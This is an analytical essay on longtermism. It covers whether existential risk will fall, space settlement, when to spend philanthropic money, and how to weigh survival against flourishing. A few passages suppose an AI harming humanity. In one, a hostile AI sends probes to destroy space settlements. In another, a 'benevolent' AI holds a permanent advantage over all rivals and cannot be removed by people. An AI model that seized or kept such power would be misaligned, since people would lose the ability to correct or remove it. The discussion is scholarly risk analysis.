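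Whether it declines far enough depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total well-being approaches a ceiling. More consumption then becomes almost worthless compared with staying alive, and people give up a growing share of it for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that under the best policy humanity has some chance of surviving forever if γ is above 1, and none otherwise. Most estimates put γ above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

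They illustrate this with a simulation that starts in 1949, puts the present risk at 0.1% a year and has it begin to fall around 2049. In the simulation, humanity's chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe, starting from the present, is about 65%. They chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

The simulation also qualifies Thorstad's claim about a short perilous period. Under its formula for the long-run trend, the risk falls by only about 0.4% of its value each year. From its peak of roughly 15% a century, it would take about 700 years to fall to 1% a century and more than 1,800 to fall to 0.01%. Yet cutting the risk over the next hundred years by a tenth would raise the chance of permanent survival by almost one percentage point. The perilous period can be long if the risk keeps falling throughout, because the value of reducing risk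 now depends on the total chance of surviving the whole period.

Their reply does not answer Thorstad's other two objections. They assume β is greater than α, which means a society could always lower the risk by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. That may be false if some dangers do not respond to spending or if safety research creates new ones, and in their model a catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. They also assume a planner chooses the best policy, even if that planner cares little about the distant future. They acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results, and cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

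In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the original model, one commenter, probably Shulman, gave rivalry as a reason for such failures. States build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that fear does not fade as they grow richer. The history of nuclear weapons supports his argument, since some of the richest countries built the largest arsenals. If rivalry is the main source of danger, growth will not end the danger unless rivals have some way to trust or restrain one another.

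### Faster or slower?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technological progress to make humanity safer can increase the danger. Many dangers last as long as humanity stays at a certain level of technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, remain a threat while no defence against them exists. If later levels are safer, faster progress means less time at the dangerous ones. In their simulation, advancing technology by ten years today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress for ever would be fatal, because any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

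Other dangers come from the act of invention, such as a risky experiment with a virus or the first use of an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner doesn't change that risk, and never doing it is safest. If experiments are more dangerous when many take place at once, inventing faster can add to the risk. And if safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of invention, speeding up technology can leave them too far behind and reduce a good chance of survival to zero.

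In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that people escape risk by outrunning it, though a passage the newsletter quotes allows that growth can be too fast. The economists also state that their work is no argument against regulating dangerous technology, because growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

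The economist Charles Jones examines invention of the dangerous kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people develop it. They can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Jones takes a year of life to be worth six times a year's consumption at the start, and this ratio grows as people get richer. They should stop when

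yearly risk × value of a year of life = growth rate

or when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. If γ is 2, the same rule tells people to stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of around 4%.

The danger in this example ends because people choose to end it, and how much risk they accept before then depends heavily on how much they value extra wealth. Jones shows what a society should do if it can stop, but a real society would have to get every company and country to stop at once.

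### Settling other planets

Sagan thought every civilisation would have to travel in space to survive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. Thorstad agrees that settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural risks are only a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Like MacAskill, Thorstad doubts that a second planet would protect much against AI, and he thinks people who set out to kill everyone with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars as well. A civilisation spread across many stars might have years of warning before a disaster reached it, but spreading that far will take thousands of years.

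Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that not every settlement has to be safe. Some groups would leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off all contact. A hostile AI or a destructive ideology could not reach them by radio if nobody was listening. Distance would make them hard to attack and leave others little to gain from trying. A few surviving settlements out of many would be enough to give humanity a long future.

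Readers of his post objected that an AI trying to kill everyone would not need anyone to listen. It could send a probe, and a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlers would also depend on machines for air and water, so they would be easier to kill than people on Earth. One reader argued that more settlements might increase the danger, because any of them could invent a weapon that could destroy all the others. Another answered that a colony would be useful long before it could support itself indefinitely, because it would only have to outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter and then send people back to Earth.

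That last point is a good one for some dangers, and *Security Among the Stars*, an essay in favour of settlement, claims that the added security would come at a manageable cost. But suppose settlements removed every danger on Ord's list except AI. If his 10% risk from AI applied to every later century too, the future would still be worth only nine centuries. Space settlement could end the time of perils only if something else dealt with AI.

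### AI as the end of the danger

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the perilous period, but sets the possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap in an argument addressed to pessimists, many of whom expect AI to be the turning point.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall suggests that the danger from AI may come only once. If superintelligent machines are impossible, they pose no risk. If people build them and survive, the worst may be over. It would then be a mistake to apply Ord's one-in-six estimate to every century, because more than half of it is the risk from this single transition.

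But this does not bring the later risk low enough. If the 10% risk from AI disappeared after this century and the other dangers stayed the same, the risk would be roughly 7% a century, and the future would be worth about 13 centuries. It is also unclear whether the danger would come only once. People would keep building new AI systems, and making the early ones safe would not make the later ones safe unless something prevented anyone from building a dangerous one.

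Rendall also suggests that a benevolent AI with a lasting advantage over all rivals might suppress the remaining dangers permanently, which would deal with both problems. The methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe for enforcing a constitution for ever could also enforce a ban on engineered pathogens or rival AI systems. This would require the same technical successes and concentration of power. The AI would also have to watch every laboratory in the world, and people would have no way to remove it if it turned out to be less benevolent than they had thought.

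Rendall gives a 5 or 10% probability that some development, whether this one, space settlement or something unforeseen, will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he replied that the figure was his subjective judgement, and that he felt confident 0.5% was too low but was more open to a higher figure. Nobody has evidence that would settle the number, but a confident critic of the time of perils would have to show that every such route to safety is very unlikely.

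More recent work on AI gives mixed support. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, says that risk falls as wealth rises in economies where humans are still in charge, but that a lack of coordination could prevent this. Once machines make the decisions, human willingness to pay for safety no longer matters. In one of their scenarios, the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a steady rate, the risk goes up by the same amount every year and humanity cannot survive indefinitely.

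Whether people get through the transition may depend on how much they learn about controlling AI beforehand. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how to pace AI development, includes a formula for how long a smaller research effort would delay a capability. Suppose that the resources available for AI research double every year and that progress is proportional to the amount people use. Using only half would delay a capability that was five years away by just under one year. Using a tenth would delay it by a little over three years. Growth in resources soon makes up for a cut, so a moderate slowdown causes only a short delay. Even a year or two could be valuable if safety research is going well, but would make hardly any difference if nobody knows how to solve the main problems.

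### How much the objections establish

In 2022, Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis was probably false. In the later paper, he calls the arguments for it inconclusive, which better describes what he has shown. He finds fault with three reasons for expecting the risk to fall, but this does not show that the risk will stay high, and he leaves out AI, the reason many pessimists would put first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe in a time of perils, but they agree with him that writers have defended it "surprisingly little, for its importance".

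Saying that the risk will stay high forever is also a bold claim. At 20% a century, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be about 1 in 5 billion. The risk was very low for some 2,000 centuries and then rose sharply within one lifetime, so we have no record of a high and steady risk to extend into the future. It could fall again, keep rising or go up and down. But reducing the risk has astronomical value only if the risk later falls a very long way, and anyone who claims that value has to give a reason to expect such a fall.

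Preventing a catastrophe could be well worth the money even if the danger never passes. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that they all die by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to the present generation alone may justify some efforts. Counting only those benefits, the same proportional cut in risk is more valuable when the risk is higher, because it saves more lives in expectation.

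## Should resources be spent now or kept for later generations?

A donor who wants to reduce existential risk can spend her money now or practise patient philanthropy, which means investing the money, or building a community of like-minded people, to do more good later.

MacAskill thinks that anyone who cares mainly about the far future should start out in favour of waiting. If civilisation may last for billions of years, a delay of two centuries loses almost none of the future that the money could improve, and the money grows in that time. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 years. The world economy would grow too, but if the fund's return were one percentage point above economic growth, its share of the economy would still be about seven times larger.

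Which figure to use depends on what the donor wants to buy. The first is better for medicines whose price stays the same. But if she hopes to influence research or politics, the sevenfold figure is closer to the truth, because the salaries of scientists and lobbyists rise with the economy, and so do her opponents' budgets. Over 20 years, her share of the economy would grow by only about 22%.

The case for waiting fails if a unit of resources does enough extra good now to make up for the lost growth. Over 200 years, it would have to do 17,000 times as much good now as later if only the sum of money matters, or seven times as much if its share of the economy matters. The choice therefore depends on how influential the present is, in MacAskill's sense, compared with the later times when a fund could be spent.

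### The inductive argument

MacAskill's argument from low priors depends on how many people will ever live. His second argument against the hinge hypothesis is that people's influence has been rising over history, mainly because they have learned more. They will go on learning, so later generations will probably have more influence than we do.

MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who could either try to do good with her money or pass it on to us. She believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. She did not know that an asteroid or a supervolcano might end human history, and could have done nothing about either. She also thought slavery was natural, approved of torture, and believed that women and people of other religions counted for less than Christian men. MacAskill considers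 these moral errors the most important reason to prefer that she leave the money to us.

MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear-cut. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had identified possible risks from AI by 1970. But nobody had yet thought of nuclear winter, scientists did not yet agree that people were changing the climate, and a donor could have done little about AI or engineered pathogens. Philosophers hardly studied the ethics of creating future people before Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984, and MacAskill doubts that anyone would reliably have put existential risk first without that work.

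He finds the same pattern when donors try to help only people alive in their own time. Eradicating smallpox in the 1970s turned out to be an enormous bargain, but so many aid projects failed that he doubts a donor could have picked it in advance.

We still have a lot to learn. Nobody knows how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, how to make good forecasts more than a few years ahead, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Parfit wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, which MacAskill thinks is in tension with Parfit's belief that we live at the hinge of history. If our ethical views are badly wrong, even well-intended efforts could do harm.

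The case for waiting weakens over time, because learning will slow down and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve. MacAskill expects that donors will eventually do better to spend a large part of their money at a pivotal moment.

The growth of knowledge is hard to dispute, but donors also need a useful way to apply it. Doctors know more about smallpox now than they did in the 1970s, but donors can no longer pay to eradicate it because that has already been done. Similarly, if this century brings extinction, lock-in or lasting safety, any later people will know more than we do but will be unable to change the outcome. The historical trend does little to show whether this will happen, because people who believe in a time of perils also expect influence to rise until the danger comes, and to fall only afterwards.

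### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen doubts that there is a trend of rising influence. MacAskill compares the present with three earlier dates but says little to show that people in 1600 had more influence than people in, say, 1200. His evidence is mainly that we are unusually influential compared with everyone before us. This is improbable in advance under his own rule that we should set our priors as if we were random members of humanity.

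The claim that later people have more influence is also surprising, since the past affects the future and not the reverse. Mogensen thinks MacAskill can say this only because his definition of influence leaves out investment. Much of what people in 1600 could do for the future was to shape the abilities and aims of later generations, and that may count as investing.

The argument also faces the problem of whose beliefs determine a person's influence. Judged by our probabilities, a donor in 1600 who paid midwives to wash their hands would have saved many lives, whether or not she knew it, and she could have done just as much good by ending slavery even if she thought slavery was natural. Mogensen solves the problem for this part of the argument by asking what she would have done if she had tried to do the most good.

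MacAskill does not clearly separate spending from investing. He has to count direct work on the far future, such as making laboratories safer for the sake of people born in a thousand years, as spending, because otherwise longtermists would have no choice to make between the two. But he gives no rule for distinguishing this work from recruiting altruists, which he counts as investment.

Mogensen also thinks the argument makes the wrong comparison. A donor today must choose between spending and investing now, so the value of spending in 1600 is irrelevant. Suppose that spending a coin and investing it would each have done 1 unit of good in 1600, and that each would do 100 units today. Direct spending has become a hundred times more valuable, but this gives a donor no reason to save.

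Mogensen's example is possible only if invested money is very likely to be lost or misused. Otherwise, if money grows and each coin does more good later, investing in 1600 must have been better than spending. In the world he describes, hardly any fund would reach distant generations intact. Our world could be like that, but to find out we would have to study how wars, governments and trustees affect long-term funds.

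Mogensen finds neither of MacAskill's arguments convincing. But he credits MacAskill with bringing rigour to the subject, and adds that the people MacAskill criticises are even less clear about what they mean by an important time.

### What a patient donor tries to maximise

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts with someone who has a fixed budget and chooses how much of it to spend at each moment from now on. She tries to maximise

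∫ e^(−δt) u(x) dt

where x is her spending at time t and u(x) is the good it does. Money that she has not yet spent earns a return r. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before, because the best projects come first, and γ measures how quickly this happens. The discount rate δ measures how much less she counts good done later.

A donor can have a positive discount rate, δ, without being impatient. Even a donor who cares equally about all generations should discount the future for the chance that she will be unable to do any good in it. MacAskill notes that a yearly risk of extinction or lock-in enters the model this way.

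Her best plan is to spend a constant fraction of her remaining money each year:

α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ

With a 5% return, a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.5%, she should spend 2% of her fund a year, and the fund will keep growing. At a discount rate of 5%, she should spend 5%, and the fund will stay the same size. At 10%, she should spend about 8%, and the fund will shrink.

When the benefits of additional spending diminish slowly, there may be no best plan. Spending more slowly would always be better, but never spending anything would be worst of all. With a γ of 0.5 and a 5% return on investment, this happens at any discount rate up to 2.5%.

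### Waiting for other people's money to run out

The formula assumes that nobody else pays for the same work. Trammell (2020) had already pointed out in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that a donor must consider how her spending schedule affects what others spend, particularly if they are less patient. Donors do differ in patience. In a survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 44% of 377 respondents applied no discount to the future simply for being later, while 10% applied one of at least 5% a year.

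When two such donors fund the same cause, even a slight difference in patience can push their spending to extremes. In the simplest stable outcome, the impatient donor funds the cause alone until its money runs out, and only then does the patient one start spending. Suppose the impatient donor has $90 million and a discount rate of 5%, the patient one has $10 million and a rate of 0.5%, the return is 5%, and γ is 1. By Trammell's formulas, the impatient donor spends about $4.6 million a year for 73 years. By then the patient fund has grown to about $376 million and starts to pay out 0.5% a year, or $1.9 million.

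The impatient donor gains from going first. She knows that the patient donor will provide for later years, so she spends all her money about 18 years sooner than she would if both had to commit to their plans at the same time. Both could do better by agreeing, for instance, that she will spend more slowly and the patient donor will share the early costs. Trammell shows that any agreement that leaves both better off can be stable, provided that each would return to their earlier spending pattern if the other broke it.

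Critics often accuse people who hold on to charitable money of hoarding it. Americans had almost $150 billion in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for future giving, according to a count published in 2020. A 2021 Senate bill would have made these funds pay out faster. Trammell replies that waiting is reasonable when other donors spend too quickly. American foundations already have to pay out 5% of their assets a year. He calculates that if impatient donors control nearly all the money in a field, such a rule could be almost as bad for a small patient donor as losing everything, because her money would have been most useful after theirs was gone.

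All this assumes that the impatient donor trusts the patient one to pay eventually. If she doesn't, she has no reason to rely on the patient donor to fund the later years.

### When the chance of loss reverses the answer

Trammell argued in an interview that the gains from waiting to spend outweigh the risks (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more good*), but this depends on how large the risks are.

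Say a donor has $1 million, which would grow to $11.5 million in 50 years at 5% a year. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that she loses it all, the money has a 78% chance of lasting the 50 years, and the expected sum is $8.9 million. If a dollar does as much good then as now, waiting has almost nine times the expected benefit of spending now.

Now suppose that every year brings a 2% chance of a catastrophe that makes the money useless, a 1% chance that a government seizes it and a 2% chance that the trustees turn to other aims. The fund then has only about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. The expected sum is about $0.9 million, so she would do slightly better to spend the money now.

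The table shows the value of waiting 50 years to spend, relative to a value of 1 for spending now. The figures in the last column apply if the good a fund does depends on its share of the world economy and its return is one percentage point above economic growth.

| Yearly chance of losing the money | If the sum matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 1.0 |
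| 2.3% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile at a yearly loss of just under 5% in the first case and about 1% in the second. Even Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe over a century is only about 0.18% a year. People who want to spend now because existential risk is high therefore have to argue that money can reduce the risk more cheaply now than later, since the chance that saved money will be useless is too small to justify spending now on its own. Evidence on this is scarce. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent forum post in favour of investing, concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

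### Estimating the discount rate

Michael Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, tried to put a number on each danger, and called the results "extremely preliminary guesses".

| Reason to discount | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Government seizure | 0% to 0.05% |
| Drift in an institution's values | 0.5% |
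| Drift in an individual's values | 10% |
| Better or worse opportunities | −10% to 10% |

The seizure figure comes from the history of 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018. Two of them, Russia and China, confiscated investors' assets nationwide, both after communist revolutions. The 0.5% figure for institutions comes from Trammell's quick look at foundations meant to last, and from an estimate that nations cease to exist at about the same rate.

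In the discussion of *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a reader objected that many old institutions lasted only by changing what they stood for. The Catholic Church today promotes quite different things from the Church of the eleventh century. If so, a fund is less likely to keep its purpose for centuries than merely to survive. The reader added that an organisation faithful to its founders must compete with others that are free to adapt. Dickens answered that a fund that kept its values, and spent less than the gap between its return and economic growth, would still gain resources relative to everyone else.

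Individuals are much less reliable. In one poll of an effective altruist's contacts, only 45% were still involved after five years. If people drift away at 10% a year, someone who plans to give in ten years has about a one in three chance of still wanting to by then. She would do better to give now or to put the money in a fund she cannot withdraw from. Donors can also spread the risk by keeping money in several countries under different trustees, so that one revolution or change of heart would not lose them everything.

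Dickens puts the total for institutions at 0.5% to 2.3% a year, leaving aside changes in opportunities. (The upper figures in his list add up to 3.75%, but his total seems to use a lower figure he also gives for AI, 1.8%.) This range is well below 5%, so waiting is clearly better if only the amount of money matters. But it includes 1%, so his estimates do not settle whether to wait if the fund's share of the economy matters.

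Changes in giving opportunities could affect the discount rate more than all the other institutional rates combined. Later donors will know more, but earlier donors may have already funded the best projects. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its most cost-effective charity needed about $3,460 in 2013 to do as much good as saving a life, and about $440 in 2019 (both in 2015 dollars). Dickens warns against taking these figures literally, and part of the fall came from cheaper deworming programmes. He expects people to learn faster in less studied fields such as existential risk. The discount rate for those fields could then be negative, in which case donors should put off most spending until the learning slows.

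*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* suggests working backwards from the rate at which people ordinarily discount the future, instead of guessing each danger separately. Neither method can show whether opportunities to reduce existential risk are getting better or worse.

### How far apart are the two sides in practice?

Patient and urgent donors may disagree less about what to do this year than about how history will go. With a 5% return and a γ of 1.5, a donor at the bottom of Dickens's range should spend 2% of her money a year, and one at the top should spend 3.2%. Both should keep most of their money invested and spend less than the 5% a year that American foundations have to pay out.

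People who want to spend now and people who want to save for later can also support the same projects. Dickens sees no clear line in practice between spending and doing research on how to do more good. A study of how to control AI systems could appeal to someone who expects dangerous AI in five years and to someone who mainly wants her successors to be better informed.

A fund can also wait and then spend quickly. Klausner (2003) reported in *When Time Isn't Money* that the Gates Foundation was paying out about 5% of its $24 billion endowment a year, but that Bill Gates had said it would spend all of it, if necessary, to distribute an AIDS vaccine once one existed. This approach is close to MacAskill's advice to save for pivotal moments.

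The disagreement is still large in some cases. The patient donor in the example of two funders gives nothing for 73 years, while someone who thinks the decisive decade has begun may want to spend nearly everything in those ten years.

Few people have set up funds to hold money for long periods. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, introduced one in 2021 in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, after almost two years of preparation. It started the fund with $1 million from supporters and opened it to the public. It planned to develop the fund for ten years and then turn it into a separate charity. If the first $1 million grew by 5% a year, it would reach $1.6 million in ten years and $17 billion in 200 years.

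The fund was still operating in 2025, when Founders Pledge listed it among its programmes and produced a *PPF impact report 2025*. By then the charity was also raising money for a Rapid Response Fund, to fill urgent gaps left by the suspension of foreign aid. Surviving for four years is very little evidence that a fund can last for centuries, because even a fund with a 5% chance of failing each year would have about a four in five chance of lasting that long.

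### If advanced AI arrives soon

Dickens's highest figure for AI came from a 2020 forecast that gave artificial general intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2043. By 2025, MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. An even chance of arrival within ten years implies a yearly chance of about 6.7%. If half of the possible outcomes would make money useless, AI alone adds more than 3 percentage points to the discount rate, which is enough to rule out waiting if the fund's share of the economy matters. If every outcome would make money useless, spending now is better than waiting even if only the amount of money matters.

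Money could become useless because everyone is dead, or because machines have made everything so plentiful that nobody needs it. But Dickens also thinks an AI could well use saved resources to keep doing good, in which case saving would not have been a waste.

Short timelines also limit how long donors can wait, because research on how to control advanced AI has to be done before the AI arrives. The returns from 200 years of compound growth would come too late to pay for it. Over five years at 5% a year, a fund grows by only 28%, so a donor should spend now if she thinks a dollar does at least 28% more good today than it will in five years. This is plausible for research in which each result builds on the last, because a later donor can't make up for lost years just by hiring more people.

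But she should not necessarily spend everything at once. MacAskill points out that researchers learned how successful deep learning would be, and therefore what technical safety work should look like, only in the decade or so before he wrote. Someone who had spent all her money in 2005 could have paid for research on the wrong kind of system. A small field may also have too few good projects to absorb a lot of money at once. In Trammell's model, with a γ of 1, no other discounting and a fixed deadline in five years, the best plan is to spend a fifth of the fund's present value each year. With no deadline and a discount rate of 0.5%, the best plan is to spend 0.5% of what remains each year.

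The main argument for holding capital through a period of rapid growth is that much may still be undecided afterwards. If machines did most of the work, most income might go to people who owned capital, and those who had lived on wages would have little to donate. If the economy doubled every year, a fund that kept pace would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. A donor who had spent everything beforehand would have no say in how people used the new wealth.

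But fast growth is not enough to justify saving. Suppose that total spending on a cause grows a thousandfold, and so does each saved dollar. The good that dollar does, compared with a dollar spent now, is

1,000^(1 − γ)

If γ is 1, the result is 1 and the donor gains nothing by waiting. If γ is 1.5, a saved dollar does only about 3% as much good as a dollar spent now, because so much other money has already gone to the best projects. If γ is 0.5, it does about 32 times as much. Waiting is also less attractive if her investments only keep pace with the economy, since her share of it stays the same. Stock in the leading AI companies might do better, but a government might also be far more likely to seize such wealth than the record since 1900 suggests.

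If the danger falls once people have survived the arrival of advanced AI, the discount rate falls too. Dickens shows that donors should then spend faster while the discount rate is high and more slowly later, but the models he compares differ on how much faster. In one, the best spending rate is 0.11% a year today and 0.10% in the long run. In another, the best spending rate today equals the full current discount rate.

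A donor can also divide her money between the periods before and after advanced AI. Suppose that γ is 1, that the two periods matter equally, and that she sees a 30% chance that her money will still be useful afterwards. She should spend about 77% of it beforehand and keep 23%, however fast she expects it to grow. She should keep less if she thinks the arrival of AI will settle almost everything, and she has reason to keep more if she agrees with MacAskill that about two-thirds of what is now open will still be open at the end of the century.

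## What does a choice between survival and extinction leave out?

Many of the arguments so far divide the future into two outcomes. In Thorstad's model, humanity either survives each century or dies out, and in Sagan's account, civilisations either get through the time of perils or perish. This keeps the reasoning simple, but it groups very different futures together.

### Between safety and extinction

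| Outcome | Are people still alive? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation collapses and recovers | Yes | No |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Yes | Yes |
| A tyranny lasts for ever | Yes | Yes |
| People live well for a very long time without much new technology | Yes | Yes, on Bostrom's definition |
| People build a good society that falls short of what was possible | Yes | Depends how far short it falls |

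A collapse followed by recovery could kill billions of people. But if civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, a delay of 10,000 years would take up only 0.001% of that time. Bostrom reasoned this way when he called past disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Anyone who gives special weight to people now alive will find this reasoning hard to accept.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that the term "existential catastrophe" covers too much. Bostrom counts a permanent halt in technological progress as one, so the term includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life with today's technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these in the same category. They also ask why a permanent return to life without farming must be a disaster for someone who cares most about freedom or equality.

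Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on which future it wants. Cremer and Kemp call this circular, because we can't tell whether humanity's potential is safe until we know what that potential is. This problem is real but limited, since people can work to prevent a nuclear winter without agreeing on an ideal future. As Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, hardly anyone wants to live through one. The circularity matters more when safety requires giving up something, such as a technology that some people think the best future needs.

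Human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. It gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. These are guesses, and Parfit thought it fairly likely that there are no aliens, but the usual argument leaves out both possibilities when it gives extinction a value of zero.

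### How good would the future be?

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the future humanity gets if it survives may be about as important as making sure it survives. The argument uses two quantities. S is the probability of getting through this century without a catastrophe that makes the future almost worthless. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity does get through, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach. Then

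expected value of the future ≈ S × F

MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival (S) and, if we survive, a future worth 10% of the best one (F). Removing all the risk would raise S by 20 percentage points, for a gain of 2% of the best future's value (20% of 10%). Raising F to 100% while leaving the risk alone would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

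In general, the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

and it is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. If S is 99% and F is 1%, the ratio is 9,801. With 65% and 50%, at the cautious end of the range in the Forethought paper, it is only 1.9.

The result depends mainly on F, which depends on how good the best future would be. The paper sets 100% at a future better than 99.99% of those one thinks possible. Suppose someone decides that the best future would be ten times as good as she had thought. F falls from 10% to 1% and the ratio rises from 36 to 396, although she has learned nothing about the dangers or about the future she expects. If she instead thinks that a peaceful, prosperous society would be 90% as good as the best possible future, the ratio falls to 0.44 and survival matters more. MacAskill thinks such a society might be only a tiny fraction as good as the best one,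 which is a claim about ethics that many people would reject.

The model also assumes that the future is good on balance, since otherwise helping humanity survive would do harm. And it assumes that almost all value lies in the distant future, so an improvement in F matters much only if it lasts a very long time. That requires lock-in, or at least a change that later generations will not undo.

Work on survival may also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But someone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, so the future she saves is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best one. This is because the badly run world is both more dangerous and less promising. The same reasoning would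 not apply to a danger such as an asteroid, which is not evidence of how well the world is run.

MacAskill regards tractability, or how much difference extra work can make, as the strongest objection to his view. Some work on survival needs no one else's agreement. A company can study how to control its AI systems, and a country can stockpile protective equipment. Rules for dividing up resources in space, or for the rights of digital minds, would probably need international agreement, and some would require people to act against their own interests. People also already want to stay alive. The American government values a life at $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. People have no comparable desire to make a good future better. New fields also take years to produce results, so Forethought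 thinks work on improving the future looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

The paper replies that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to work on it. But this is one case, picked after the field had grown, so it is weak evidence of how often hopeless-looking fields become useful. The paper estimates that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival and is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. If these figures are right, working on flourishing is roughly 100 times better than working on survival. The paper concludes only that the two are at least comparable, which seems suitably cautious given how much the scale depends on F.

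The lower the risk of catastrophe this century, the more the quality of the future matters by comparison. With F still at 10%, lowering that risk from 20% to 1% raises the ratio from 36 to 891. A critic could therefore show that estimates of extinction risk are exaggerated without showing that little is at stake. Defenders of the hinge hypothesis still have to explain why this century offers a better chance than later ones to improve the future.

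### Damage without a turning point

Calling a time decisive also suggests that a catastrophe would happen at a particular moment. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive route, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with a slower, accumulative one. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken the institutions that people rely on, until a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

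In her example, set in 2040, forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Household devices give criminals a way into essential networks, mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people riot and no longer believe what officials tell them. Governments can't cooperate because each has its own crisis, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

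Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This explains how the damage could spread everywhere, but not why survivors would be unable to rebuild, which many accounts of extinction also leave unexplained. Her scenario is therefore more convincing as a route to a global disaster than to a permanent one.

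One objection is that such a process is too complicated to predict. She replies that the complexity is real and that simpler models ignore it. She recommends watching for signs that society is becoming fragile, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She recommends central controls, like those on nuclear weapons, for a sudden AI takeover. A government can do both, but one that expects only a single dramatic event may neglect the monitoring.

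Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about climate change. They think it is naive to ask whether climate change is an existential risk, because what matters is how much it increases other risks. For example, governments might hide some of the warming by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. That could look fairly safe, but if a war or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for years, the hidden warming would arrive all at once.

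The turning point in cases like these is hard to pinpoint. Suppose a large blackout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a healthy society and a 1 in 5 chance of destroying one that has weakened over decades. Nearly all of the danger came from the weakening, even though historians might date the collapse to the blackout. Each decision in those decades may have mattered little, and the best time to act would have been long before anything looked like an emergency.

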